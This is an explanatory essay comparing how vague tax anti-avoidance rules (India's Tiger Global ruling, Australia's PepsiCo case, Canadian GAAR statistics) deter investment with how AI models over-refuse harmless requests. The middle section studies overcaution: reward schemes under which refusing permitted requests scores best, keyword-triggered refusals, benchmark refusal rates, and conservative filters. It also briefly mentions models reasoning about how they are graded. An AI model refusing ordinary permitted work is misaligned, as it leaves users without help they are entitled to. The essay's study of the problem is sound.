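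### A US test of tax uncertainty

In *Real Effects of Tax Uncertainty*, Jacob, Wentland and Wentland (2022) studied uncertainty more directly, though not under a GAAR. In 2010 the US Internal Revenue Service began requiring companies with assets of at least $100 million to list their uncertain tax positions on a form called Schedule UTP. These positions are claims made where the law is unclear. By 2014 the agency had lowered the threshold in stages to $10 million.

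The law on those claims stayed the same, but companies worried that the form would lead to more audits. Jacob and colleagues compared investment by companies just above the threshold with investment by companies just below it, and with the first group's own record back to 2005. They focused on unusually large investments, such as a new chemical plant, because a company often has to raise money for these and an unexpected tax bill could leave it short.

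According to a summary by George Mason University, where one of the researchers worked, companies that had to file the form delayed large investments by 4.5 months on average. Their investment also fell by 0.27% of total assets, a 5.3% decline. The delay was 18 months when compared with companies that never had to file, but those companies were smaller and were recovering quickly from the recession. The shorter delay is therefore the safer figure, although the researchers controlled for size.

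The form had no measurable effect on acquisitions, research spending or employment. The 5.3% decline is a better measure of lost activity than the delay, because a delayed plant still gets built.

Even this study doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because a company that expected more audits would also expect to lose more of its doubtful claims and pay more tax. But some of the results fit uncertainty better than higher expected tax. *Real Effects of Tax Uncertainty* reports that managers kept more cash as a buffer and that the effect was concentrated among companies with limited access to finance. A company that knows its bill will rise by $1 million can plan for it, whereas one that might owe anything up to $5 million has reason to hold cash and delay building a new plant.

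A GAAR could have a larger effect than the form because it can override rules that a company thought were clear. It could have a smaller effect if officials rarely use it and companies know this. The study shows that uncertainty about tax can hold back ordinary investment, but its 5.3% figure is not an estimate of any GAAR's effect.

### Tiger Global and India's older investments

India's GAAR took effect in April 2017, with an exemption for investments made before then. In January 2026 the Supreme Court of India put that exemption in doubt. The case concerned Tiger Global, a New York investment firm that held shares in the online retailer Flipkart through companies in Mauritius. Flipkart's parent company was in Singapore, but much of its value came from India. Tiger Global had invested before April 2017 and sold shares to Walmart in 2018. Its Mauritius companies claimed that India's tax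 treaty with Mauritius exempted the gain from Indian tax.

India Briefing's *Tiger Global India Tax Case Explained* (2026) reports that India's Authority for Advance Rulings decided against the companies in 2020, but the Delhi High Court decided for them in 2024. On January 15, 2026, more than seven years after the sale, the Supreme Court decided against them.

The dispute over the exemption concerned two clauses of India's income tax rules. The first excluded from the general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) any income from the transfer of investments made before April 1, 2017. The second, quoted by the Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates, applied the GAAR to any arrangement that produced a tax benefit after that date, "irrespective of the date on which it has been entered into". The second clause began with the words "without prejudice to" the first, so an investor could reasonably assume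 that the first would prevail.

A shareholding bought in 2012 and sold in 2018 falls under the first clause because of its purchase date, and under the second because the tax benefit arose on the sale. According to an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq, the Supreme Court treated the second clause as weakening the first. As a result, the exemption gave little protection to anyone who sold after April 2017, when owners of older investments would need it.

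The Court also found that the Mauritius companies were conduits for avoiding tax. It held that a tax residency certificate, in which a foreign government confirms where a company is resident, doesn't prevent Indian officials from examining what the company really does. Supreme Court Observer reports that the Court also limited the treaty exemption to direct transfers. Tiger Global's sale was indirect because the shares were in a Singapore company that owned assets in India.

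The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warned that the ruling also cast doubt on official circulars and earlier Supreme Court decisions that investors had relied on. A tax tribunal in Delhi cited the ruling within about two weeks. Bloomberg's *Tiger Global’s Tax Ruling Casts Pall on India’s Buyout Sector* (2026) predicted effects on other firms that wanted to sell long-held stakes.

A ruling in 2026 came too late to deter investment before 2017, but it could discourage owners from selling and persuade new investors that Indian exemptions are unreliable. Nobody has yet measured either effect. The investment study by Cowx and Kerr includes India's adoption of its GAAR, but its data end in 2019, when investors could still expect the exemption to hold.

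The government responded in under three months. On March 31, 2026, India's Central Board of Direct Taxes amended the rules so that the GAAR does not apply to income from the transfer of investments made before April 1, 2017, even if the sale comes later. Business Standard (2026) described this as restoring the government's original intent for the GAAR. The board could fix this part of the dispute quickly because it was about a date. An amendment could not as easily settle how much business a Mauritius company must do to count as more than a conduit.

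The amendment left several questions open. AZB & Partners (2026), another Indian law firm, pointed out that officials could still challenge an older investment under "substance over form". Indian judges developed this doctrine without any statute, and it lets a court tax a transaction according to what it really is instead of what the documents call it. Officials could also rely on anti-abuse clauses in the tax treaties, and a residency certificate alone was still not enough to claim a treaty benefit.

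The government dealt with part of this on December 4, 2026. IANS's *CBDT eases tax treaty claim process for pre-2017 foreign investors* (2026) reports that holders of older investments can now support a treaty claim with a short form, a residency certificate and evidence of when they invested. Later investors must disclose much more, including their owners, directors, employees, bank accounts and management meetings. According to Business Today's *Finance Ministry notifies new tax residency rules* (2026), the new rules also limit further scrutiny of the older investments. The Court's broad approach to substance and the GAAR still apply to newer investments.

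### Does a GAAR make ordinary business less certain?

Business critics often describe a GAAR as a "smell test", in which officials reject whatever seems wrong to them. They argue that a company can follow every specific rule and still not know what it owes. Tiger Global's case gives this complaint some support, because its companies relied on a written exemption and won in a High Court but lost on appeal.

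Defenders reply that a properly limited GAAR needn't trouble ordinary companies. *Designing a General Anti-Abuse Rule* argues that officials should use a GAAR only in egregious cases, not to rewrite tax law.

Some defenders go further and argue that a GAAR can make tax law more certain for ordinary businesses. Without one, a judge who wants to stop an abusive scheme may strain the meaning of the provision it exploits. That meaning then applies to every company that uses the provision, including those with no scheme. With a GAAR, the judge can cancel the scheme's tax advantage without changing the provision's usual meaning.

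India's experience supports half of this argument. After the government exempted older investments from the GAAR, their owners still faced the judge-made doctrine of substance over form. According to Nishith Desai Associates, Indian officials must go through several stages of review before they can invoke the GAAR. The doctrine doesn't require those reviews, so an investor exempt from the GAAR may have fewer protections than one subject to it.

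But India's Supreme Court relied on the GAAR and on substance over form in the same judgment. If judges keep their older doctrines after the legislature adopts a GAAR, companies have to worry about both. A GAAR can therefore improve certainty only to the extent that courts stop using those doctrines, or at least stop straining the meaning of specific provisions.

There is also some evidence that investors don't object to stricter enforcement as such. Cowx and Kerr cite a 2025 study by Ferguson, Krupa and Laux, which found that foreign investment rose in developing countries that took part in a programme that sends experienced tax auditors to help them. More competent officials may be easier to predict, and an honest investor might value that more than the chance of escaping an audit.

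On balance, the evidence supports the critics' claim about uncertainty but not their broader claim about GAARs. Uncertainty about tax delays and reduces ordinary investment, at least among US companies short of finance. Foreign investment also falls after a country adopts or strengthens a GAAR, but it falls by a broadly similar amount after a country introduces a numerical limit on interest deductions, so higher tax probably explains much of the loss. The defenders' claim that ordinary companies gain certainty is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about courts rather than measurements.

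A better test would follow companies with no history of avoidance, whose tax bills a GAAR shouldn't raise. If they cut investment after a GAAR took effect but not after a numerical limit did, vagueness would be the likely cause.

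## Is a model's over-refusal the same kind of caution?

Unlike tax authorities, AI researchers can change the penalty or the wording of a standard, retrain the same model and count how often it over-refuses. Over-refusal, when a model refuses a request that its own guidelines would allow, is the counterpart of a needlessly cancelled factory. For example, *OR-Bench* (2024), a large collection of test prompts, includes a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for, both of which a model should answer.

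A model that refuses to help the shopkeeper may be acting like an anxious company under a vague GAAR, which avoids anything close to the limit because it can't tell where the limit is. Or the model may have learned to associate the word "shoplifting" with refusal, in which case it isn't weighing anything.

### When refusing scores best

Hedging can arise in training when graders punish a harmful answer more than a needless refusal. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, used a reward deliberately tilted this way. On a request labelled risky, a refusal earns 3 points and an answer loses 3. On a request labelled benign, an answer earns 1.5 and a refusal loses 1.5. A harmful answer therefore scores 6 points below a refusal, while a needless refusal scores only 3 points below an answer.

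Suppose a request belongs to a group that the model can't tell apart, and the grader labels 40% of that group risky. The expected scores are:

- refuse: 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.3
- answer: 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 1.5 = −0.3

The request is probably harmless, but refusing it scores better. In general, if the penalty is *H* for a harmful answer and *N* for a needless refusal, refusing scores better whenever the chance of a "risky" label is above *N* / (*H* + *N*). That threshold is one-third here, and it would be about 5% if *H* were twenty times *N*.

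A vague standard keeps that chance above zero. The model can learn to answer the shopkeeper's question if graders always pass it, but if they pass one version and fail a nearly identical one, training rewards whatever does best on average. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier OpenAI policy under which models refused any prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or too closely resembled such a prompt. Two graders could easily disagree about what counts as "too closely".

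Labelling errors have the same effect, even when the error rate is equal for harmful and harmless requests. Suppose 20% of a group of requests are really harmful, but the grader mislabels a quarter of the harmful ones and a quarter of the harmless ones. The share labelled risky is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 35%, which is just over the threshold. Because most of the requests are harmless, most of the errors label a harmless request as risky. The error rates may also differ. *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a system for applying written safety policies, predicts that disputes over one set of test prompts will fall mainly in a narrow "safe but sensitive" band, where a human or automated judge reacts to a keyword or reads a hazard category too broadly.

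The reward in the multimodal study also has a label for ambiguous requests. In the original version, refusing one of these scores 2 points and answering scores 0.5, so refusing always scores higher. In a second version, refusing scores −0.2 and answering scores 0.5. The threshold between risky and benign requests barely changes, from 33% to 36%. Most of the difference in the incentive to refuse comes from how the designers chose to treat ambiguous requests, much as the burden of proof can decide a close GAAR dispute.

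### Alarming words

An older, rival explanation is lexical overfitting, in which a model links a word such as "killing" to refusal regardless of the rest of the sentence. Röttger and colleagues, who built the test suite *XSTest* (2023), concluded that this was the likely cause of needless refusals. The suite contains both unsafe prompts and harmless ones with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Even GPT-4, which rarely failed the test, refused to give email addresses for public bodies such as Britain's National Health Service, presumably because such a request resembles one for private data.

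Hedging is a poor explanation for these cases. If a grader would object to the question about computer processes one time in a thousand, refusing it makes sense only when the penalty for a harmful answer is at least 999 times the penalty for a needless refusal. In the reward above, it is twice as large. A model would refuse this question as a hedge only if it could not tell the question apart from a threat of murder, and that failure would then explain most of the refusal.

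A model can apparently learn to refuse in response to innocent phrasing, as well as alarming words, when harmful requests share that phrasing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful parts from harmful training prompts and left the other wording unchanged. For instance, "write a step-by-step guide to stealing a car" might become "write a step-by-step guide to". In the model's internal representations, harmless queries that it refused were closer to these remainders than harmless queries that it accepted were.

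*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on responses that opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason with models trained on the reason alone. The models that saw stock refusals refused more harmless requests. So did models whose training responses opened with a fixed neutral phrase unrelated to safety. We wouldn't expect this from hedging, because a neutral phrase changes neither the standard nor the penalty for breaching it. The researchers concluded that the regularity of the responses and their association with particular words both affect needless refusal.

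Models also over-refuse when the labels are right. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. No grader scores the output, so there is no explicit penalty to hedge against. The paper reports that in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model, harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes form visibly separate groups in a middle layer but increasingly overlap in deeper layers. The model has the information needed to tell them apart, but that information seems to become less distinct closer to the output.

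Their explanation for the drift towards refusal concerns gradients. A gradient is the set of parameter changes that training derives from an example. Gradients from harmful examples resemble one another, so their effects accumulate, while gradients from harmless examples point in scattered directions. Let *ḡ* be the combined gradient from the harmful examples. For a harmless look-alike, let *a* be the gradient from its correct, helpful answer and *r* the gradient it would have if the target were a refusal. A small training step of size *η* on the harmful examples then changes the log-ratio of refusing to answering the look-alike by about

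*η* × (*r* − *a*) · *ḡ*

where the dot measures how far two gradients point the same way. Chen and colleagues found that *ḡ* was closer to *r* than to *a*, which tends to make the expression positive. Each lesson in refusing a harmful request is then also a small lesson in refusing its harmless neighbour. This isn't quite a reaction to keywords, but it is much closer to cue-learning than to hedging.

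### Telling the two apart

If over-refusal is hedging, it should shrink when developers rebalance the penalties or clarify the standard. If it is cue-learning, it should shrink when they add matched harmless examples, so that "kill" appears as often before an answer as before a refusal.

In practice each remedy affects both causes. Giving harmful examples less weight in training reduces the penalty for a harmful answer, so a hedging model should refuse less. Chen and colleagues' account predicts the same, since those examples would pull the model less towards refusal. Chen and colleagues decided against this remedy because it might weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests. Matched examples break the link between a word and a refusal, but they also clarify the standard by showing the model where the line is.

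Even so, matched examples don't seem to be enough. Chen and colleagues trained on harmful prompts, plainly harmless prompts and harmless look-alikes with correct answers, but still chose to change the training method. Their version removes the part of each look-alike's gradient that lies along the directions shared by harmful examples, and adds a term that pushes the two groups apart inside the network. It beat the next-best method by up to a relative 14.03% on over-refusal and 1.20% on safety.

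Some results from reinforcement learning, where a grader scores each response, support the hedging explanation. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trained a model that can ask clarifying questions, using a reward with separate weights for safety and for avoiding over-refusal. In early experiments with roughly equal weights, the model swung between refusing harmless requests and complying with unsafe ones. The researchers then gave safety a much larger weight. A model that only reacted to fixed words would be less likely to swing like this, so the balance of rewards probably matters too.

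There may be causes that fit neither account. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that the safety of final answers stopped improving early in training. Harmful and harmless prompts shared a single limit on how far training could move the model from its starting point, and the resulting mismatch made over-refusal worse. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found partial support for the idea that no single direction inside a model captures over-refusal across tasks. We would expect this if over-refusal had several causes, but the finding doesn't identify them.

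A sharper test would check which refusals disappear after a modest rebalancing, which raises the refusal threshold a little. A hedging model should start answering the requests whose chance of a "risky" label lies between the old and new thresholds, whatever words they contain. If a model relies on cues, its remaining refusals should depend on the words in the request. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) already measures how much individual words drive refusal, and researchers could compare that measure with the rate at which graders disagree about each request.

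For now, the most plausible explanation is that cues cause refusals of plainly harmless requests, such as the one about a computer process, and that hedging contributes to refusals of borderline ones, such as the shopkeeper's question. The evidence for cues is better, because researchers have produced needless refusals without any penalty or labelling error.

### How often models over-refuse

A model that answers everything never over-refuses, so researchers have to test harmless and harmful prompts together. Röttger and colleagues wrote the prompts in XSTest by hand. Cui and colleagues generated the 80,000 prompts in OR-Bench automatically and added a separate set of toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, also measures both needless refusals and harmful compliance.

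Rates published in 2026 range from zero to about two-thirds. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take audio, using harmless queries that seem harmful. Gemini-2.5 refused 66.20% of them on average, Qwen3-Omni 48.80% and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.40%. The rates fell for every model when the researchers supplied a written description of the background. At the other extreme is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. It covers requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with these results:

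| Model | Needless refusals, no system prompt | Needless refusals, claude.ai | Harmful responses, no system prompt | Harmful responses, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |

The rate of needless refusals is a share of harmless prompts, and the rate of harmful responses is a share of harmful prompts. Anthropic grades responses to harmful prompts strictly, so a response that discourages drug use but includes procedural detail can still count against the model.

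The gap between 66% and 0% probably reflects differences between the tests at least as much as differences between the models. *AOR-Bench* tests models on harmless queries that seem dangerous, and audio may remove context that a written request would supply. Anthropic's prompts are about sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users get needless refusals.

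The difference between the columns is more informative. The claude.ai website gives the same trained model a system prompt, standing instructions that include safety guidance. For all four models, this reduced harmful responses and increased needless refusals. With Fable 5.1, harmful responses fell by 4.86 percentage points and needless refusals rose by 0.34 points. But harmless requests are presumably far more common than harmful ones. If 100 sensitive but harmless requests arrived for every harmful one, the instructions would cause about seven needless refusals for each harmful response they prevented. That may be justified to prevent help with a weapon but not to prevent bad dieting advice.

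The system prompt's effect also shows that instructions can change how cautious a model is without retraining, as a warning from the tax authority might change how cautious a company is. But *XSTest* found that the system prompts it tested often made models oversensitive in inconsistent ways, which looks more like a reaction to cues.

Newer models don't always trade one error for the other. In cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvement on both measures over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, with fewer refusals of harmless requests and fewer excessive caveats. This is consistent with the hedging account, because a model that can better distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones has less uncertainty to hedge against,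 even if the penalties stay the same.

Users can still get refusals when the model's own refusal rate is zero, because developers add separate filters that these tests leave out. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that queries on some topics would go to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had tuned the filters conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives higher figures from two outside testing firms. Artificial Analysis saw the switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

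*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% to stop fewer harmless requests, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. In September the company kept a wide safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, citing the model's greater abilities. This is the closest match to over-deterrence in tax, but the cautious party is the developer. Anthropic knew that its filters stopped some harmless requests and accepted this because it feared a worse error.

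Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. This makes the scores easier to defend but excludes many of the cases in which a vague standard would lead a model to hedge.

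### A reward for partial answers

OpenAI's work on safe completions changed the reward so that a model no longer had to choose between answering fully and refusing. Yuan and colleagues score each response for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1, and multiply them:

reward = *h* × *s*

A response scores zero if it is a severe violation, however helpful, or if it is safe but helps nobody. A refusal can still score above zero if it includes an explanation and useful alternatives.

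Suppose, using invented numbers, that the grader would find a severe violation in a full answer 40% of the time. A full answer with *h* = 1 then has an expected score of 0.6. A general overview with *h* = 0.7 and a 5% chance of a violation has an expected score of about 0.67. A refusal with good alternatives, at *h* = 0.3, scores 0.3, and a bare refusal scores 0. The model still does best by hedging, but it now does so by leaving out detail, whereas under the earlier reward, with the same 40% risk, it did best by refusing.

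OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. Graders used to ask whether the user was seeking instructions. They now ask whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, based on factors such as step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting. "Materially" is still a standard, but graders can apply it by reading the response instead of guessing the user's intention.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model, one trained with refusals and one with safe completions, that were otherwise as similar as they could make them. Human reviewers judged pairs of responses to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing which model wrote which. They rated 13% of responses unsafe under refusal training and 10% under safe completions. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained response more helpful in 30%, and the rest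 were ties. The share of responses in the worst safety category was a third lower with safe completions.

The experiment has no before-and-after count of refusals, and helpfulness scores are an imperfect substitute. In a larger comparison graded by a model on a four-point scale, helpfulness rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on benign and ambiguous ones. Much of the gain therefore came from better responses to people the model should not fully help, and a politer refusal with safety advice counts as more helpful than a bare one. Safety also fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to less severe failures.

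The best evidence on over-refusal itself comes from a test on 620 prompts about biological risk, including harmless ones that looked dangerous. The safe-completion model was as safe as the other model and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. The hedging explanation predicts this kind of improvement, but the experiment changed the policy, the reward and the example responses together, so we can't tell which change mattered.

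### Where the legal comparison fails

The railway in Craswell and Calfee's model loses profit whenever it runs fewer trains, which limits how many it will cut. A language model loses no profit when it refuses a request, so if its reward covered only safety, refusing every request would earn a perfect score.

Any incentive against over-refusal has to come from the developer, through a penalty for needless refusals or a score for helpfulness. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, for example, uses a separate helpfulness reward for harmless prompts, the average of scores from a general reward model and an LLM judge. The developer sets both the incentive to refuse and the incentive to help, whereas a legislature has to take the profit a company expects from a factory as given. Persistent over-refusal may therefore reveal more about the developer's priorities, or about flaws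 in the training, than about how a rational actor responds to a vague standard.

The railway also knows that a court may judge it, and adjusts its conduct in advance. Training can produce behavior that looks like prudence without the model anticipating judgment or estimating risk. Some models do consider in their written reasoning how somebody will grade, reward or monitor them. OpenAI calls this "metagaming" and looks for it in GPT-6 Astra. But the results from supervised fine-tuning show that over-refusal doesn't depend on such reasoning.

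This affects how quickly caution changes when the standard does. A company can revise its plans as soon as its lawyers read an amended GAAR. But changing the reward has no effect on a model that has finished training. The model will keep refusing the shopkeeper until its developers retrain it or give it different instructions.

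## How inconsistent are human rulings under a vague standard?

A company that calls the courts inconsistent may mean that another judge would have decided its case differently, as Tiger Global could say after winning in Delhi and losing in India's Supreme Court. It may also mean that judges have become stricter, so that a plan they accepted in 2005 would fail today. Or it may mean that courts treat similar plans differently because of how advisers packaged them. The Government of Canada gives the example of Canadian Pacific, which kept the tax benefit of borrowing in a weak currency because the loan also raised money, though a company that restructured an existing loan for the same benefit might have lost it.

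Only disagreement between judges makes the result depend on who hears the case. When doctrine shifts, every taxpayer in a given year can still get the same answer. The packaging problem comes from the wording of the test, so it can arise even if one consistent judge decides every case. Counts of wins and losses in court combine all three.

### PepsiCo's eleven judges

In PepsiCo's dispute with the Australian tax commissioner, judges disagreed about the same set of documents. In 2009 PepsiCo and another company in its group, Stokely-Van Camp, which owns the Gatorade brand, made agreements with an unrelated bottler, Schweppes Australia. Schweppes would buy concentrate at an agreed price, make the drinks and sell them under the group's trade marks. The agreements did not mention a royalty (a payment for using the trade marks). Schweppes paid a PepsiCo subsidiary registered in Australia, which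 passed almost all the money to a group company in Singapore.

The commissioner argued that part of the price of the concentrate was really a royalty, on which the American companies owed Australian tax. As a fallback, he relied on the diverted profits tax, which is in the same part of the statute as Australia's GAAR. It covers large multinational groups and applies if a principal purpose of a scheme was to save tax. The rate was 40%, according to EY's *Australia's High Court dismisses Tax Commissioner's appeal in PepsiCo* (2025).

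The courts therefore had to decide whether the price included a royalty, whether the American companies had received it, and whether the diverted profits tax applied if they owed no royalty tax. The first two questions concern the meaning of a contract and of an ordinary tax provision, and only the third concerns an anti-avoidance rule.

The trial judge found for the commissioner in November 2023, and the ATO (2023), the Australian tax office, welcomed the decision as a landmark. The Full Federal Court reversed it in June 2024. On August 13, 2025, the country's highest court dismissed the commissioner's appeals by four judges to three. The judgments in the High Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025) also recount the answers of the judges below, which gives these totals:

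| Court | Royalty in the price? (yes–no) | Received by the American companies? (yes–no) | Diverted profits tax? (yes–no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Court, 2023 | 1–0 | 1–0 | 1–0 |
| Full Federal Court, 2024 | 1–2 | 0–3 | 1–2 |
| High Court, 2025 | 3–4 | 0–7 | 3–4 |
| All judges | 5–6 | 1–10 | 5–6 |

Two judges picked at random from these eleven would disagree about the royalty 55% of the time, which is the most that eleven people can disagree on a yes-or-no question. A panel of three picked at random would find a royalty 42% of the time. On who received the money, two random judges would disagree only 18% of the time. (The judges did not work independently, since each court read the judgments of the one below.)

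The royalty dispute depended on whether one can split a bargain into parts. The High Court's minority thought the agreements formed a "single, integrated and indivisible" transaction. It reasoned that Schweppes would not have wanted the concentrate without the brands, so whatever it paid for one was partly payment for the other. The minority added that if judges accepted the label on the price, companies could avoid the tax by never using the word "royalty". The majority replied that Schweppes had given other things in return for the trade marks, including a promise to build up the brands in Australia, and the commissioner had never argued that the price of the concentrate was inflated.

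The reasoning in the Full Federal Court explains why the same five judges sided with the commissioner on both the royalty and the diverted profits tax. The two judges in the majority said they would have found the forbidden purpose if the price had included a royalty. The dissenting judge, Justice Colvin, said he would not have found it if the price had included none. All three therefore applied the anti-avoidance test the same way to each reading of the contract, but they disagreed about which reading was right. Citing the case as a 6–5 split over an anti-abuse standard overstates how much disagreement the standard caused.

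In the High Court, though, the judges did disagree about how the standard applied. The diverted profits tax requires a comparison with a "reasonable alternative" to the scheme, the kind of hypothetical that Arnold criticised in the Australian GAAR. The minority thought the American companies could reasonably have sold the concentrate themselves at the same price, as the agreements allowed, and would then have received the royalty. The majority thought any agreement with a royalty in the price would have been a "fundamentally different arrangement".

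The judges also weighed the same evidence of purpose differently. The tax supposedly avoided was about 1% of what Schweppes paid. The majority called this negligible and counted it strongly against a tax purpose. The trial judge, whose reasoning the minority accepted, agreed that the sum was not large but thought it was enough to support the commissioner's case. PepsiCo had sold concentrate to independent bottlers since the early 1900s, and the majority considered this good evidence that the arrangement was commercial. The minority gave it only slight weight because PepsiCo had not explained in detail why it used that pricing in 2009. The statute lists the factors judges must consider but doesn't assign them weights, so two careful judges can consider the same factors and reach opposite conclusions.

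The majority did not need to decide the question of purpose, so its remarks on it don't bind later courts. The rest of the ruling may not settle much either. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *ATO's Decision Impact Statement on PepsiCo* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the commissioner confined the decision to its "unique" facts and predicted that few other cases would share them. The law firm points out that one of the supposedly unique facts was that PepsiCo had followed the standard business model of its industry.

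### Canada's 26–26 split

A single hard case can't show how often judges disagree. Canada has published figures on its GAAR going back to the rule's adoption in 1988. Knowledge Bureau's *CRA Gives Guidance on GAAR Rulings* (2013) gives the count for June 2013, and International Tax Review's *The Canadian General Anti-Avoidance Rule* gives the count for that September. The Government of Canada later published figures to March 2021. The table covers cases that auditors referred to the committee of officials that reviews proposed uses of the GAAR. The last row instead covers cases in which officials considered the GAAR at the audit stage.

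| Date | Cases considered | GAAR recommended or applied | Results in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | 1,125 | 865 (77%) | 52 files: government 26, taxpayers 26 |
| September 2013 | 1,163 | 897 (77%) | 54 cases: government 28, taxpayers 26 |
| March 2021 | about 1,600 | about 80% | 24 government losses since *Canada Trustco* (2005) |

If the last two rows measure the same thing, officials applied the GAAR in about nine out of ten of the cases they considered between those dates. Either the committee had become more willing to approve or auditors were sending it stronger cases, and an outsider can't easily tell which. When Canada's Auditor General tried to check the revenue agency's claim that the committee had approved 77 of 80 referrals in 2012, a third of the decisions had no documentation.

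The government's 24 losses give a rough idea of where the standard causes trouble. It lost 11 because the judges found no abuse, 7 because tax was not the primary purpose and 6 because there was no tax benefit. So in the other 13 cases, the taxpayer won without needing the abuse test, which is the vaguest part of the standard.

Most disputes never reached a judge. The 52 litigated files are about 6% of the 865 in which the committee had recommended applying the GAAR by June 2013. In 487 of the 865, the GAAR was only a secondary argument, so the parties might settle or fight on other grounds.

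### Why an even split proves little

Litigated cases are not a random sample of disputes, and this distorts the win rate, so the 26–26 split doesn't show that Canadian judges decide at random. Lawyers call this distortion a selection effect. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), by the law professor George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein, gave the standard account of it.

A trial costs both sides money, so they have a reason to settle whenever they roughly agree about who would win. Suppose *T* is the tax in dispute and *C* is what a trial would cost the two sides together. The authority puts its own chance of winning at *a*, and the taxpayer puts the authority's chance at *t*. The authority will accept anything above *a* × *T* minus its costs, and the taxpayer will pay anything up to *t* × *T* plus its costs. There is a sum that suits them both unless

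(*a* − *t*) × *T* > *C*

With $10 million in dispute and total legal costs of $1 million, the tax authority and the taxpayer go to court only if the authority's estimate of its own chance of winning is more than ten percentage points above the taxpayer's estimate of that chance. In a clear case the two estimates are close together, say 95% and 93%, and the taxpayer gives in. In a case near the legal line, a small error can make each side think it will win.

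Suppose judges never disagree. They score every plan for abusiveness from 0 to 100 and strike down anything above 50. The parties know this but may misjudge a plan's score by a point or two. Plans that score 20 or 80 never reach court, while plans between 48 and 52 do, and the authority wins about half of them. Suppose the judges then become much harsher and move the line to 30. Once the parties learn of the change, they litigate plans between 28 and 32, and the authority again wins about half.

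Canada's 26–26 split could therefore have come from perfectly consistent judges or from judges deciding at random, so it doesn't show whether the rulings were consistent. Arbitrary judging can also be missing from the statistics altogether. If both sides believe that the outcome depends entirely on which judge they draw, and both put the authority's chance at 50%, then *a* equals *t* and they settle.

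Priest and Klein's model predicts a nearly even split only under certain conditions, including that both sides have about the same amount at stake. A tax authority often has more at stake. The Auditor General described how Canadian officials reassessed other taxpayers who had used a similar plan and then waited for a court to rule on it. Losing such a case costs the government far more than the tax in dispute, so it has a reason to concede weak cases and fight strong ones. It should then win more than half of the cases that go to trial.

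### Have Canadian judges become stricter?

By June 2013 the government had won half of its GAAR cases, but its record had improved over time. It had won 18 of the 31 cases decided since *Canada Trustco*, so it must have won only 8 of the 21 before. The revenue agency credited its own better understanding of the GAAR. If that is right, officials had learned which cases to bring, and the judges may not have changed how they ruled.

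Lawyers at the firm Osler thought that judges had shifted toward the government in GAAR cases. Their seminar, published as *Current assessing trends* (2019), compared cases before and after *Oxford Properties*, a 2018 decision in which the Federal Court of Appeal sided with the government. Taxpayers won about 55% of the earlier cases. In the later ones, the government won 63% in the Tax Court and 86% in the Court of Appeal. The Court of Appeal had reversed the Tax Court in 3 of 24 GAAR cases over 16 years, then did so in 3 of 7 over two years. Al Meghji, who argued *Oxford Properties* for the taxpayer, acknowledged that he might be talking of a shift just to excuse his loss.

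There are too few cases to prove much. If the six reversals had fallen at random among the 31 appeals, three or more would have landed in the last seven about 11% of the time. Without *Oxford Properties*, which the lawyers used to choose the dividing line, the corresponding chance is about 25%.

Still, the selection model predicts a sudden run of government wins just after a shift in doctrine. When the imaginary judges move their line from 50 to 30, the cases already on their way to court have scores near 50, and the authority wins all of them. Tax disputes last so long that this could go on for years. The win rate should then drift back towards half, even though the law is still as strict as it was just after the shift. So a change in the win rate can reveal a shift in doctrine, but its later return to normal doesn't mean that the judges have moved their line back.

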